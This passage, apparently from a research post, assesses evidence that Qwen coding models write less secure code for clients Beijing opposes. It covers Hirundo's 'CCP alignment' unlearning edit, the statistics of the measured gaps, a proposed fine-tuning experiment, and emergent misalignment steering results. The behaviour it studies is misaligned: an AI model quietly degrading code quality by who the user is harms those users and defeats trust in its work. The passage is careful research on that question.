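The comparison between contractors controls well for distraction and general caution, because the two phrases differ only in the country. Corpus associations and emergent misalignment remain possible causes. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* notes that Hirundo tested only one task, chosen because it had shown the clearest gap among 11 in a small trial. The size of the gap may therefore not be typical.

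Hirundo then edited the model to remove what it calls "CCP alignment", and none of the three gaps remained statistically significant. Luria concludes that the vulnerability is in the weights and that removing the alignment removes it. The vulnerability must be in the weights, because Hirundo ran the model without external filters. But this does little to identify the cause, since the weights reflect the corpus as well as post-training.

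The second claim needs a direct comparison of the gaps before and after the edit:

change in gap = (US rate − Chinese rate, original model) − (US rate − Chinese rate, edited model)

With 190 programs per client in each model, the margin of error for this change is about 14 points, treating each program as independent. The original gap was 11 points, so this comparison alone could not rule out chance even if the edit removed the gap completely. Two other gaps disappeared, which makes a real change more likely, though one of them also involves the US contractor. The edited model still had a significant gap between the US contractor and a neutral client. Hirundo interprets this as the bias moving from the client's country to its type of organisation.

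It is also unclear what the edit removed. Hirundo describes the method as behavioural unlearning, which trains a model to drop one behaviour while keeping others. Schneier (2026), in *Bias in Qwen3-Coder Model*, asked for more details of the method. A suitable control would be a second copy of the model that went through the same amount of unlearning aimed at an unrelated behaviour, such as writing long comments in code. If the gap closed in that copy too, removing the political alignment would not be the reason.

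Uren (2026) points out in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West* that the code was poor for every client. Uren also contrasts Hirundo's description of the earlier findings as "early evidence of backdoors" with CrowdStrike's suggestion that the effect was unintended.

### The fine-tune that would decide the matter

A direct test would begin with a Western model that writes equally secure code for all clients. Researchers would give copies of it the training described at the start. The training data for every copy would include the same ordinary coding examples and no insecure code. They would also train one copy on state news, to test for associations learned from the corpus. Each copy would then write the same programs for a neutral client, a Tibetan charity, a Falun Gong group, the Islamic State, and American and Chinese defence contractors.

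| Explanation | Copies that should write weaker code | For which clients |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction | All of them, and probably the original | Any with an unusual description |
| General caution | Those trained on general safety examples or refusals | The Islamic State as well as Falun Gong |
| Corpus associations | The one trained on state news | Those that the news portrays as hostile |
| Emergent misalignment | Those trained on state-approved or censored answers | Mainly those that Beijing opposes |

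The copy trained on state-approved answers without refusals matters most. If it wrote weaker code for the Tibetan charity, and the copies trained on safety examples and frank answers did not, then approved political answers would be enough to cause the problem, and neither a habit of refusing nor the subject itself could explain it. If the copy trained on state news also wrote weaker code for the charity, either censorship training or training data could be the cause, so weaker code alone would not be evidence of censorship training. If none of the copies did, the cause might be something the experiment lacked, such as a Chinese corpus combined with Chinese post-training, or deliberate training on insecure code.

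The test would have to be larger than Hirundo's. Researchers would need about 590 programs per client from each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting an 11-point difference between two copies' gaps at the usual 5% significance threshold. They would also need several copies of each kind with different random seeds.

A gap could come from emergent misalignment or from a simple negative association with certain names, and activations could help distinguish the two. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identified a small set of directions, present before fine-tuning, that carry the general misbehaviour. Blocking them during fine-tuning on bad examples reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to an untouched model raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. If blocking the same directions during training on state-approved answers also prevented the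 insecure code, that would directly support CrowdStrike's explanation. A negative association with particular names would be the better explanation if the copy still wrote weaker code for the Tibetan charity.
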